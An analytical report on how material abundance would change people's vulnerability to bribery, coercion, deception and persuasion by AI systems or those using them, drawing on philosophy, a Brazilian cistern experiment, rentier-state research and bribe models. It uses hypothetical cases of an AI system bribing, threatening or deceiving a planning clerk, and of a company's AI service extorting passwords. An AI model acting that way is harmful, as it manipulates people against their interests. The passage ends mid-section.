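# Which social vulnerabilities to AI manipulation shrink or grow with material abundance

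## The question and the four routes of influence

Social vulnerabilities to AI manipulation are the features of people's situations and minds that let an AI system, or someone using one, get them to act against their interests or their considered judgement. Some are economic, since a person who needs the next pay cheque will do things for money, or for fear of losing it, that a person with savings would refuse. Others, such as trust in a familiar voice or the wish to be well thought of, have no obvious connection with income. Advanced AI could make goods and services far more plentiful, and could also give whoever controls it better ways to influence people. Such methods already exist in some form. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could shift what participants believed and did, in experiments with 10,101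 people in Britain, the United States and India. So it matters which vulnerabilities would fade as people became materially secure, and which would not.

### Four approaches to one clerk

Suppose a clerk in a town's planning office approves new electrical substations, and an AI system working for a developer is trying to get her signature without waiting for a new safety inspection. It could offer her a year's salary. It could warn her that the developer will use its influence with her employer to get her fired if she refuses. It could send her a forged inspection report. Or it could show her, truthfully, that an identical substation on the same street passed last month, and argue that the rules let her reuse the result.

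The offer is an inducement: it gets her to act by holding out something she wants. The warning is coercion, which works by threatening to make her worse off if she refuses. The forged report is deception, which works by causing a false belief. The argument is persuasion, in the narrow sense that philosophers call rational persuasion. It gives her reasons and information that she can examine, and it succeeds only if they survive the examination. (Many researchers, Akbulut and colleagues among them, use "persuasion" more loosely, for any attempt to change a belief or an action.)

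Telling an offer from a threat is harder than the clerk's case suggests. *Coercion*, Maximilian Kiener's entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual test, which is that an offer proposes to make someone better off than some baseline and a threat proposes to make them worse off. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1969 that the baseline could be either what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what the slave is owed. Nozick counted it as a threat because the slave would prefer the moral baseline.

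Some proposals are offers on any baseline but still leave a person little choice. In Joel Feinberg's example, which Kiener retells, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the child's mother, who is poor, has sex with him. Feinberg called this coercive; philosophers who think that only threats coerce disagree. Whoever is right, the millionaire's leverage (how much he can get her to do because of what he can give or withhold) comes entirely from her inability to get the treatment elsewhere. If she could, she would lose nothing by refusing. Many of the disputed cases between inducement and coercion are like this, and material security would prevent them even if the dispute were never settled.

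The four routes probably respond differently to wealth because they influence the clerk in different ways. The offer and the threat change what will happen to her if she signs or refuses, while the forged report and the argument change what she believes about the substation. Her bank balance directly affects how much a year's salary or a lost job means to her, but not whether a forgery looks genuine. If money helps her spot the forgery, it must do so indirectly, for instance by leaving her less worried and less hurried when she reads it.

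### Where manipulation fits

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving a person or by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. This is close to a definition that Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978. Manipulation in this sense is not a fifth route. The forged report is manipulation because it deceives. The open offer of a year's salary is not, but it becomes manipulative if the system, having learned that the clerk gambles, waits to make it until the evening of a heavy loss.

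Whether an act counts as manipulation can depend on the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a borderline case from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient does not take a certain drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course, but feels intimidated, wants to stay on good terms with the doctor, and takes it. The doctor has not lied. The doctor's displeasure would be unpleasant, but most adults would not find it overwhelming, so "coercion" seems too strong. The doctor's goodwill is a kind of reward, but nobody would call it a bribe. Faden, Beauchamp and King classed such cases as manipulation. Theorists who define manipulation as hidden influence would have trouble agreeing, since the patient can see exactly what the doctor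 wants.

Philosophers have not settled these boundaries. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) records a disagreement over whether deception is a kind of manipulation or manipulation a kind of deception. *An Elusive Concept* (2025) surveys the attempts so far and suspects that no definition will work. For this report, it matters more that the doctor can withhold approval, and being richer doesn't give a patient any more of it. An AI assistant that the clerk consulted every day, and that responded coolly whenever she hesitated, might gain some of the same influence over her, whatever her salary.

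### Material abundance and Keynes's two kinds of need

Material abundance is a condition in which nearly everyone has secure access to the goods and services they need, whatever their work. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the economy after AI has replaced human labour, points out that abundance would still be finite, and that there will be prices and money as long as many parties trade with each other. Bribes would therefore still be possible, though it is uncertain how much anyone would do for one.

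John Maynard Keynes gave the classic reason for thinking the answer might be "less" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Writing during a depression, he predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. Barring major wars and large population growth, he thought humanity might by then have solved its economic problem or be within sight of doing so. He divided needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours' situation. They feel relative needs only if satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows." Keynes thought people could soon meet their absolute needs, at least well enough that they would rather spend their energies on something other than getting more. But relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general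 level. Economists now call things whose value depends on having more or better than others positional goods.

Keynes's division leaves out needs such as company, affection and attention, which a person can want without wanting more of them than the neighbors have. These needs are not relative in Keynes's sense, but a general rise in production does not obviously meet them either. What stays scarce under material abundance therefore probably includes more than rank.

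### Two hypotheses

According to the security hypothesis, secure people are harder to bribe, threaten and deceive. Franklin Roosevelt made the political case in his 1944 State of the Union address, quoting an old maxim, "Necessitous men are not free men", and adding that dictatorships are built out of hungry people without work. The reasoning is simplest for offers and threats. Extra money usually does less for people the richer they are (its marginal utility falls), so a given bribe tempts them less. People with a good outside option, meaning the best they can get if they refuse, also have less to fear from refusing. The extension to lies is more speculative and depends on whether hardship makes people worse at judging what they are told.

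The rival view, the displacement hypothesis, is that influence moves to whatever stays scarce. John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, nearly reversed Roosevelt's claim. Galbraith wrote that a hungry man doesn't need to be told he needs food and is immune to advertising, which works only on people whose bodily needs are so well met that they are unsure what to want next. A recent form of the hypothesis starts from Herbert Simon's remark that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention. Kirgis (2026), in *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI*, applies this to AI by asking what each thing that AI makes plentiful will use up. For example, plentiful machine-written language makes it harder to find words that a real person stands behind, and plentiful validation from chatbots makes it harder for people to judge their own work. The essay does not test these conjectures.

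Galbraith and Roosevelt contradict each other less than they seem to. A hungry man can be easy to recruit, as Roosevelt held, and still be hard to talk into a new breakfast cereal, as Galbraith held. An employer or a party boss exploits his need for food, while an advertiser appeals to desires he has no leisure to form. Friedrich Hayek also noticed a gap in Galbraith's argument, which is that people can acquire a desire from others without being manipulated into it. According to Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, Hayek granted that people learn most of their wants from what they see around them, but replied that the same is true of the love of music and literature.

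A further possibility is that wealth makes little difference in either direction. *Phishing for Phools*, by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, argues something close to this. It uses "phishing" to mean getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interests and not their own. Akerlof explained in an interview with the IMF (2015) that in a competitive market somebody takes up every opportunity for unusual profit, so somebody will exploit any human weakness that pays. This reasoning doesn't depend on how rich the targets are. According to a review that quotes the book, real income per head could rise five-and-a-half-fold, and then do it again, and "we will still be in the same predicament." However, if abundance made people's money less worth taking, the argument would hold only if phishers wanted something else from them, such as their votes or their access to a building.

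J. Bradford DeLong, an economist at Berkeley and a former US Treasury official, brought these ideas together in *Economics In The Age Of Abundance* (2016). DeLong begins with food. In Georgian England, then the richest society in history, poor boys whom a charity sent to sea were 15 centimetres shorter than the sons of the gentry. A century later, American workers still spent 40 cents of every extra dollar on more calories. Today about 1 per cent of the American labour force can grow enough food for the country, another 1 per cent can transport and distribute it, and most other food workers are making it tastier or more convenient. DeLong argues that economists' first task is still to find ways to spur equitable growth, since about a third of the world struggles to get enough to eat. Their second is to develop a theory for societies that already have plenty, where "the central challenge will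 be to help people protect themselves from manipulation."

DeLong argues that material abundance would make people easier to manipulate by reducing the role of work. Many people get their self-esteem from their jobs, and as labour becomes a smaller part of the economy, more of them will feel left out. They would then be easy prey for swindlers, tobacco companies, "the guru of the month" and governments that run lotteries.

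This is a short newspaper argument, and DeLong offers no data for the link between lost self-esteem and gullibility. His claim is also more about losing one's job and place in society than about having enough. If a society had plenty of both goods and respected roles, which is possible in principle, his reasoning would give no cause for alarm. His examples also relate to wealth in different ways. A swindler like Bernie Madoff needs clients with savings to lose, whereas lotteries take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. Still, DeLong makes the displacement hypothesis more definite by naming a mechanism that researchers can look for.

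### Why the average person may not be the one who matters

Suppose the security hypothesis is right about bribes, and material abundance makes the typical person ten times less likely to take one. How much safer this makes the town depends on how many people the briber needs.

If the developer's AI system needs votes, it has to win over thousands of people, and a tenfold fall in the share who will sell their vote cuts the number of votes it can buy about tenfold. If it needs one signature, and any of a hundred officials around the country can give it, only one of them has to yield. If each official yields with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^100. A tenfold fall in *p*, from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, lowers this chance only from above 99 per cent to about 39 per cent.

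People in these positions are gatekeepers, such as officials, engineers and software maintainers, whose jobs give them access to something an influencer wants. The calculation is crude and errs in both directions. Approaching a hundred people also gives a hundred people the chance to report the attempt, which protects the town. But a briber who can study the officials first will go to the weakest of them, and can spend a sum on that one person that would be absurd to spend on every voter. Many gatekeepers are also already well off, so general abundance would change their circumstances less than other people's. A vulnerability can therefore nearly disappear from a population but remain a serious problem for the institutions that population relies on.

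### Three things that "more money" can mean

The clerk might become richer while nobody else does, everyone might become richer together, or her income might stay the same but stop depending on her job. Writers on abundance often fail to distinguish these changes, but each has a different effect on the offer and the threat she faces.

To illustrate how wealth affects the offer, we can assume, as economists often do, that a person's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their income. The clerk earns £30,000 a year and the developer offers her another £30,000, so her gain is ln(60,000/30,000), or about 0.69. If she alone becomes ten times richer, the same offer gives her ln(330,000/300,000), or about 0.10, roughly a seventh of the earlier gain. But if everyone becomes ten times richer, the developer can offer £300,000 and her gain is again 0.69, so on this assumption general growth does not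 make her harder to bribe.

The assumption may well be wrong at high incomes. The logarithm never flattens out completely, but Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which can be satisfied, from the desire to rank above others. If the clerk's absolute needs reach a point where she prefers to turn to other things, the second £300,000 mainly buys her a higher place among her neighbours, and how much she will do for it depends on how much she cares about that. Rank also separates the two cases, because she rises above her neighbours when she alone gets richer but stays where she was when everyone does.

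For the same reason, the behaviour of today's rich is an uncertain guide. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes called the rich "our advance guard" in the promised land and thought that most of those without duties or ties had "failed disastrously" to live well there. But he expected people in general to do better with a little more experience. He thought the critical difference would come when freedom from need became so general that it changed what people owe their neighbours.

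Unconditional income weakens the threat of dismissal. Suppose the clerk still has £30,000 a year, but would keep receiving it if she lost her job. If dismissed, she would lose the work itself, her colleagues and perhaps her good name, but no money. The bribe attracts her just as much as before. Suppose instead that her salary triples and still depends on her job. The same bribe tempts her less, but the threat of dismissal frightens her more because she would lose more income.

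Material abundance, as defined above, combines general wealth with income that does not depend on work. Researchers can seldom observe that combination. A typical cash experiment gives money, with few conditions, to hundreds or thousands of poor households, while the wealth of the people around them does not change. It can show an income effect, which is how behaviour changes when people have more money but the rewards of each activity stay the same. General abundance would also change those rewards, such as what a job pays, what a thief can sell and what a briber can afford. The resulting changes in behaviour are substitution effects, and a grant to a few households reveals little about them.

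## Coercion: dependence and the ability to refuse

A threat to dismiss the planning clerk can sway her only if her job gives her something she wants and couldn't easily get elsewhere. The sociologist Richard Emerson built a general theory of power on this idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A controls, and shrinks as it becomes easier for B to get elsewhere. The drawbacks of an alternative limit how much it reduces dependence. A job offer from the next town would make the clerk less dependent on her employer, but a two-hour commute would offset part of that effect.

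Emerson thought it meaningless to call someone powerful without saying over whom, since a person can dominate one neighbour and take orders from another. In his account, the resources that give one person power over another could be anything from oil to "ego-support", and he noted that someone who depends on another person for love and respect might let that person draw them into crime. Plentiful goods should therefore weaken the hold of people who supply goods, but do little to weaken the hold of people who supply love or respect.

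Workers also have some power over employers, because employers depend on them. Emerson derived four ways for an unequal relationship to become more equal. The weaker party can come to want the stronger party's goods less or find another source of them, or the stronger party can come to want the weaker party's contribution more or lose other sources of it. Material abundance gives the weaker party another source of goods. But a strike relies on the employer having no other source of labour, so AI that could do the strikers' jobs would weaken them even if it also made everything they buy cheaper.

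People under pressure sometimes make it easier for themselves to give in, which Emerson called cost reduction. The clerk might decide that second safety inspections were always a formality. She would feel better about signing, but she would still depend on her employer as much as before and be no better able to refuse the next demand.

### Threatening to withhold what one never owed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified form of Robert Nozick's analysis, in which one person coerces another by credibly announcing a bad consequence if she does something, so that she refrains partly to avoid it. (A demand that she sign a form also fits, because the bad consequence follows from not signing.) Whether a consequence is bad enough to make the proposal a threat depends on the baseline it is compared with. The slave owner in the previous section proposed to keep doing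 something he had no right to do. A person who proposes to stop doing something he never had to do is harder to classify.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes Nozick's example of a drug dealer who tells a regular, addicted customer that he will stop selling to him unless the customer assaults somebody. This is a threat if the baseline is what normally happens, which is that the customer gets his drugs, but an offer to keep selling in exchange for the assault if the baseline is what the dealer owes him, which is presumably nothing. Nozick uses the baseline that the recipient prefers, so he counts it as a threat, because the customer would rather go on buying as usual.

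Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* is the standard modern treatment, would probably disagree about the dealer. He argues that a proposal is a threat only if it would leave the person worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights, and that a threat is coercive only if the person has no reasonable choice but to give in. The addict may well have no reasonable choice, but he has no right to the drugs, so on this view the dealer's proposal is probably not a threat.

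The same problem would arise with an AI service. Suppose an engineer does all her banking, shopping and correspondence through one company's AI assistant, and her contract lets the company close any account without a reason. The company tells her it will close hers unless she hands over the passwords to the town's water system. If she has no right to the account, Wertheimer's test might not count this as a threat, although the demand is plainly wrong. She would still lose the service she relies on if she refused. Her loss would depend on what she expected to have, so the normal course of events is the more useful baseline for measuring her vulnerability.

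### What a threat is worth

The simplest measure of a threat to withhold something is the value of what a person has now minus the value of their best alternative. Suppose an inspector's job is worth £40,000 a year to her, and her best alternative is casual work worth £10,000. Dismissal would cost her £30,000 a year. If the law guaranteed everyone at least £35,000 a year whether or not they worked, dismissal would cost her only £5,000.

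The guarantee in this example raises lower incomes to £35,000. A universal grant of £35,000 would instead be paid on top of whatever the inspector earns, giving her £75,000 with the job and £45,000 without it, so the gap would still be £30,000. The grant helps her only because £30,000 matters less to someone who has £45,000 left. The last column of the table shows this effect, assuming, as in the previous section, that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income.

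| Her situation | If she complies | If she refuses | Loss in money | Loss in wellbeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job, with casual work as the alternative | £40,000 | £10,000 | £30,000 | 1.39 |
| Same job, with income guaranteed up to £35,000 | £40,000 | £35,000 | £5,000 | 0.13 |
| Same job, with a £35,000 grant to everyone | £75,000 | £45,000 | £30,000 | 0.51 |
| Single supplier of all her goods, no alternative | £200,000 | £0 | £200,000 | no finite limit |
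| Same supplier, with a slightly worse rival | £200,000 | £190,000 | £10,000 | 0.05 |

In the fourth row the inspector is five times richer than she was in her job, but she gets everything from one supplier. It can threaten her with a loss of £200,000, nearly seven times the original threat. Logarithms give absurd results at zero, and in practice she would probably still get some food from someone. If she could still get £10,000 of goods elsewhere, she would lose 3.0 in wellbeing, more than twice what dismissal threatened in the first row. A rival supplier that is only slightly worse removes nearly all of this leverage.

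A threat also has to be believable. If the inspector thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that her employer would dismiss her, a £30,000 threat has an expected cost of £3,000. Employers often have reason not to carry out such threats, because they would have to find and train a replacement. A company with a hundred million customers loses almost nothing by closing one account, so its threat to do so is easier to believe, unless the news would drive other customers to a rival.

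This arithmetic doesn't apply well to threats of violence. A robber can threaten people who need nothing from him except to be left alone, and their protection comes from police, locks or distance. A higher income buys some of that protection but also gives the robber more to take. Blackmail, which a later section covers, likewise works on people who need nothing from the blackmailer except silence.

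### The case for an unconditional income

John Stuart Mill thought that social pressure could be as effective as law against anyone who depended financially on other people's goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his remark that people "might as well be imprisoned, as excluded from the means of earning their bread." Several recent philosophers have proposed to give everyone financial independence. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), Philippe Van Parijs argued that being free to do something requires the means as well as the right, so a just society would pay everyone an income without requiring them to work. Karl Widerquist defends such an income because it gives people "the power to say no". In Philip Pettit's republican theory, people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kindly master is therefore still unfree, because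 the master could change his mind.

Their theories differ, but together they suggest an argument with four premises:

1. A person is not fully free while somebody else can make it unaffordable for them to refuse a demand.
2. People who own too little to live on have to work for others, on terms they can't afford to refuse.
3. A livable income that doesn't depend on work would let them refuse.
4. Whoever pays the income would not gain a similar hold over them.

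If all four are true, an unconditional income would make people freer and harder for an employer, or an AI system acting for one, to coerce.

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive wage offers*, reports Nozick's view that a worker who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation isn't coerced if the employers are acting within their rights. Zimmerman objected that this makes coercion an essentially moral concept, and proposed asking whether the person making the offer is blocking something better. Suppose a destitute man on an island accepts work for very low pay. Zimmerman would call the offer coercive if the employer has been stopping anyone from building boats, because the man could otherwise have left, but not if the employer merely found him there. One can reply that the coercion lies in stopping the boats, not in the job offer. Either way, the island is a useful model for an AI company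 that buys up its rivals and then offers generous terms.

The obvious objection to the claim that people with little property have to accept whatever terms they are offered is that employers compete for workers. A worker with ten possible employers does not depend on any one of them. Widerquist answers that such a worker still has to work for someone. That is a good reply about whether people are free in general, but it matters less for the clerk, who faces one improper demand from one employer and would be nearly as safe with a good job offer as with a guaranteed income. However, the ten employers might all use the same AI system to screen applicants, and if it marked her as uncooperative, she would still depend on her current employer.

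Whether people could afford to refuse would depend partly on the size of the income, because it would replace wages only up to its own amount. Many incomes that governments have tried were far too low to live on (Finland's trial in 2017 and 2018, described in a later section, paid €560 a month). Some people need much more than the average, for instance because of an expensive illness. Some jobs also come with housing or the right to stay in a country, which an income doesn't replace. The idea that an income would make refusal affordable is most plausible for someone who dislikes the job and needs only the money.

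The premise that the payer gains no hold over people is the weakest of the four, because an income is unconditional only as long as the payer keeps its promise. One answer, in line with Pettit, is to make the payment a legal right, so that no official can stop it at will. That right would protect people only if courts and voters could make the government obey. If officials could quietly suspend payments to critics, an inspector who criticised them would move from the second row of the table back to the first.

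### Cisterns and votes in Brazil

A field experiment in Brazil comes close to testing whether a secure alternative lets people refuse. In the country's dry north-east, poor rural families often ask local politicians for water, medicine or medical treatment and support them at elections in return, an exchange political scientists call clientelism. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) examines whether families would take part in it less if they had another way of coping with drought.

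They found 1,308 households without piped drinking water, in 425 clusters of neighbours across 40 municipalities. They randomly chose 189 of the clusters, and in January 2012 a charity began building each household there a free cistern, a concrete tank that could hold 16,000 litres of rain from the roof or water from a delivery truck. Each cistern cost about $1,000. Interviewers questioned the adults soon after the local elections in October 2012 and again a year later.

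In the comparison group, 17.7 per cent of people had asked a politician for some private benefit. The share was 3.0 percentage points lower, or about a sixth, among those assigned a cistern. It was still 2.7 points lower when the researchers excluded requests for water, which suggests that the cisterns also helped families manage other needs, such as medicine. Nearly all the change came from people who had talked to a local politician at least once a month before the campaign. Their requests fell by 10.9 points, from 28.5 per cent, while the researchers detected no effect on anyone else.

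The researchers also estimated that being assigned a cistern made a person 10.1 percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor seeking re-election. Brazil assigns each voter to a particular electronic voting machine and publishes each machine's totals, so they could compare machines at the same polling place that had more or fewer voters from families assigned cisterns. Challengers gained about as many votes as the mayors lost, and turnout hardly changed. The 10.1-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

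These numbers probably understate the effect of having a cistern. By the first round of interviews, only about two thirds of the chosen households had their cistern, while a fifth of the comparison households had got one from elsewhere. A year later the shares were 91 and 65 per cent, because the federal government had unexpectedly expanded its own programme. The researchers compared people by whether their household was assigned a cistern, regardless of whether it had one, which keeps the comparison fair but shrinks the measured difference.

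Ma, Monpetit and Nordstrom later reproduced the main results but questioned how Bobonis and colleagues had identified people in clientelist relationships. Bobonis and colleagues showed in their *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"* (2023) that the effect was still concentrated among these people under a stricter definition.

A mayor who rewards a supporter with a water truck may also be coercing her. A family that has come to rely on the truck can lose it, and politicians sometimes pass over people who publicly backed the losing side. Bobonis and colleagues compare the arrangement to insurance, in which people pay premiums in votes and make claims when something goes wrong. That would explain why the cisterns affected votes more than requests, since policyholders pay every premium but claim only in bad times. The cisterns gave families another kind of insurance,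 so they could leave this one. This is Emerson's second way of balancing a relationship, finding another source, and it worked even though the cisterns made no detectable difference to the families' wealth.

The cisterns did not make people less likely to accept a campaign gift in exchange for their vote. The study does not establish why, but someone who no longer needs the mayor's help can still take his gift and, if the ballot is secret, vote for his opponent. The security seems to have reduced politicians' power over people more than it reduced the appeal of their gifts.

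This result may not fully carry over to general abundance. The researchers built an average of 14 cisterns per municipality, among some 49,000 people, so the mayors had no reason to change their methods. The researchers say politicians might do so if vulnerability fell across a whole district. A mayor whose voters all had water could start withholding building permits or public jobs. It also matters who supplied the cisterns. An international development agency paid for them, and local politicians had no say in which households received one. If mayors had controlled the cisterns and their upkeep, the families might have become more dependent on the mayors.

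### Does coercion belong to scarcity or to surplus?

The Brazilian mayors owed part of their influence to drought, which fits a more general view that coercion is an adaptation to scarcity. In a group that lives close to starvation, one member's mistake can kill others, so the group forces everyone to conform, and the threat of exile is terrible because few people survive alone. A richer group can trust its members and forgive their failures with less risk, and members can leave more safely.

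The opposite view is that a surplus makes a ruling class possible, because some people must produce more than they eat before others can live on the difference. Hunter-gatherers who may go hungry next month tend to build networks for sharing food and caring for the sick. Despots, lasting inequality and large-scale warfare appear more often where there is a surplus, as in farming societies and among the fishing peoples of the Pacific Northwest, whose coast was unusually rich in salmon and shellfish.

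Both views generalise about many societies and surely have exceptions, and they conflict less than they seem to. Scarcity makes people want food badly, so they depend more on whoever has some. But a would-be chief in a band that lives on scattered game has little to withhold, because everyone else can hunt the same animals. Dried salmon and grain keep for months, so an armed group can guard the store and decide who eats. A society with such stores can have more food per person than the band and still leave its members less free to refuse.

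The previous section's definition of material abundance requires *secure* access to goods, so goods that a supplier can cut off at will do not count, however plentiful they are. Secure and insecure abundance could look the same for years, because people would live equally well under both until someone refused to do something the supplier wanted.

### When one supplier provides everything

The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, a country whose government gets most of its money from a resource such as oil and not from taxing its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) uses these states to illustrate how AI could change the relationship between governments and citizens. Most governments need their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. This need has often pushed them to provide schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator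 needs police who will follow orders. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could tax AI companies instead of citizens and increasingly replace officials and soldiers with machines.

The state could make up for lost wages by sharing out the wealth that AI produces, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would solve the economic problem by creating a political one. Citizens who live on state payments and pay little tax lose leverage they have long had over the state, while the state gains "economic leverage over humans". In Emerson's terms, citizens become more dependent on the state as the state becomes less dependent on them. In the severe outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy. In the milder one, people lose influence but stay rich, and they might have everything they want as long as nobody chooses to take it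 away.

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, is more pessimistic about whether the wealth would be shared. Drago and Laine argue that governments and large companies look after ordinary people because they bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can affect who stays in power. AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason, leaving people to rely on the second or on charity.

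Oil states differ widely in how they treat their citizens. The essays quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, and both were very poor when their long-serving rulers took power. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

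Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, explain such differences by the threats rulers faced. They studied Oman in the 1960s and 1970s, tested the idea on data from around the world, and concluded that rulers of oil states provide generous welfare when subversive movements threaten to overthrow them. The danger from some Omanis was enough to make the government start spending on its people, whether or not they supplied its revenue.

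Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with advanced AI. A government with good enough surveillance could find rebels early, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat those it missed. They also point out that a ruler who buys off a population can go back to repressing it once the danger has passed. Their preferred example is Norway, which had a stable democracy and a capable civil service long before it found oil, and whose oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. That order matters for the argument about unconditional income, because Norwegians could already remove their government when the state became rich.

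### How good is the comparison with oil?

Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that earlier studies had compared countries with many lasting differences, some of which might explain both their reliance on oil and their politics. When they followed the same countries over time, they found no general tendency for oil to prevent democracy. But foreign companies took much of the oil income in many producing countries until the 1970s, so a long historical record includes decades when rulers had little of it to distribute. Ross (2013), in the review *Politics of the resource curse*, concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. That would matter to people living under such governments even if oil seldom turned democracies into dictatorships.

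Norway may also be weaker evidence than the essays suggest. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. The commenter also questioned whether a handful of actors would keep control of roughly equal AI systems for long.

AI also differs from oil in that a rival can build a second AI but not a second oilfield. If several companies sell systems of similar quality, a customer can mostly ignore a threat to cut her off (the last row of the table). Developers also cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded and can run on their own machines. But competition between AI companies would not protect the customer if they all depended on one government for electricity or permission to operate, or if one government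 provided the money she used to buy their services.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to Kulveit and colleagues, disputes that humans as a whole would lose economic power. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies, land and machines, and AI could invest the income for them. If AI systems earned money themselves, governments could tax it. The response therefore predicts that wealth and power will concentrate in a small number of people. It argues that everyone losing power is much less likely unless AI systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

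This is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it does little to help the inspector. If she has only one supplier, the threat is just as large whether twelve shareholders or a machine decides to carry it out. The response does suggest a way to protect her, since owning capital would give her an outside option. She would need enough of it to live on, and courts that would protect it from the people who wanted her signature.

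According to the same response, gradual problems leave time to react, and people will understand them better once they appear. This is plausible up to a point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence, and a society that noticed this loss might well interrupt AI's progress. But people would also be losing some of their ability to react. Workers can strike for a guaranteed income while employers still need them, and soldiers can refuse to enforce its withdrawal while the army still relies on them. If people wait until AI has replaced both, they will have to ask for the guarantee from the government or company whose power it is supposed to limit.

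## Inducement: how wealth changes the price of cooperation

The Brazilian families who got cisterns needed their mayors less, but they were as willing as before to trade a vote for a campaign gift. Whether wealth makes people harder to bribe depends on what the bribe has to make up for. If the planning clerk signs, she risks punishment, may feel guilty, and has some work to do. Her price is the smallest sum that outweighs all of this.

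### Becker's gamble

The economist Gary Becker worked out the standard model of the risk in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that paper, argues that a theory of crime doesn't need a special account of criminals' characters. They weigh gains and losses like anyone else, but one of the losses is uncertain. The expected wellbeing from a crime is

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

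where p is the chance of conviction, f is the punishment expressed in money, Y is what the person will have if she gets away with it, and U is the wellbeing that a given sum brings her. She commits the crime if EU is higher than her wellbeing from staying honest. A higher p or a higher f makes that less likely.

The effect of wealth is ambiguous. Suppose the clerk has £50,000, her wellbeing rises with the logarithm of her wealth, and taking a bribe carries a one-in-ten chance of a £20,000 fine, though she keeps the bribe either way. The fine costs her £2,000 on average, but she would want about £2,460 to run the risk, because losing £20,000 would hurt her badly. If she had £500,000, the same fine would hurt her much less, and she would want only about £2,040. She would therefore accept a £2,200 bribe only if she were richer.

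Now suppose that conviction instead costs her two fifths of whatever she has, perhaps because it ends a well-paid career. With £50,000 she still wants £2,460, but with £500,000 she wants £24,600. Richer people have more to lose but can bear a given loss more easily, and which effect is stronger depends largely on the punishment. Fines fixed in pounds deter people less as they get richer, but prison and professional disgrace probably deter them at least as much.

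This creates a problem for the security hypothesis. A guaranteed income protected the inspector in the previous section because losing her job would hurt her less, so she could refuse an improper order. But dismissal is also a common punishment for taking bribes, so with the same income she also has less to lose if she is caught taking one, unless the law adds some other penalty.

Becker's formula also assumes that people treat probabilities consistently, which experiments routinely contradict. The briber can also influence p, the chance of conviction. An AI system that pays through channels the police can't trace lowers p, which lowers the clerk's price regardless of her wealth.

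### The smallest sufficient bribe

The calculation is simpler if D stands for everything the clerk dislikes about signing (guilt, risk and effort), measured in units of wellbeing, and if D stays the same as she gets richer. A bribe b is just large enough when

U(w + b) − U(w) = D

where w is her wealth. With logarithmic wellbeing the left side is ln((w + b)/w), which gives

b = w(e^D − 1).

Her price is a fixed multiple of her wealth, so a large enough bribe would work however rich she became. If D is 0.05, the multiple is about 0.051, and she would sign for about £2,560 if she had £50,000 and about £25,600 if she had £500,000.

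Now let her wellbeing be −1/w, which also rises with wealth but flattens out sooner. The same steps give

b = Dw² / (1 − Dw).

The units of wellbeing are different here, so D needs a different value to represent a similar reluctance. Setting D to one millionth makes the price at a wealth of £50,000 about £2,630, close to the logarithmic figure. At £500,000 the price is £500,000, so the briber has to double her wealth. From £1,000,000 upwards no sum is enough, because −1/w is always below zero. Any payment therefore adds less than 1/w to her wellbeing, and at that level of wealth 1/w is no more than D, the wellbeing she loses by signing.

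### How quickly money loses its value

The two cases differ in how fast the marginal utility of money falls. Economists often describe this with an exponent, η, where one more pound is worth 1/w^η to a person with wealth w. The logarithm has η = 1 and −1/w has η = 2. For small bribes the price is roughly D × w^η, so a tenfold rise in wealth multiplies it by about 10 when η = 1 and by at least 100 when η = 2. The values of D in the table are chosen so that all four people have nearly the same price at £50,000.

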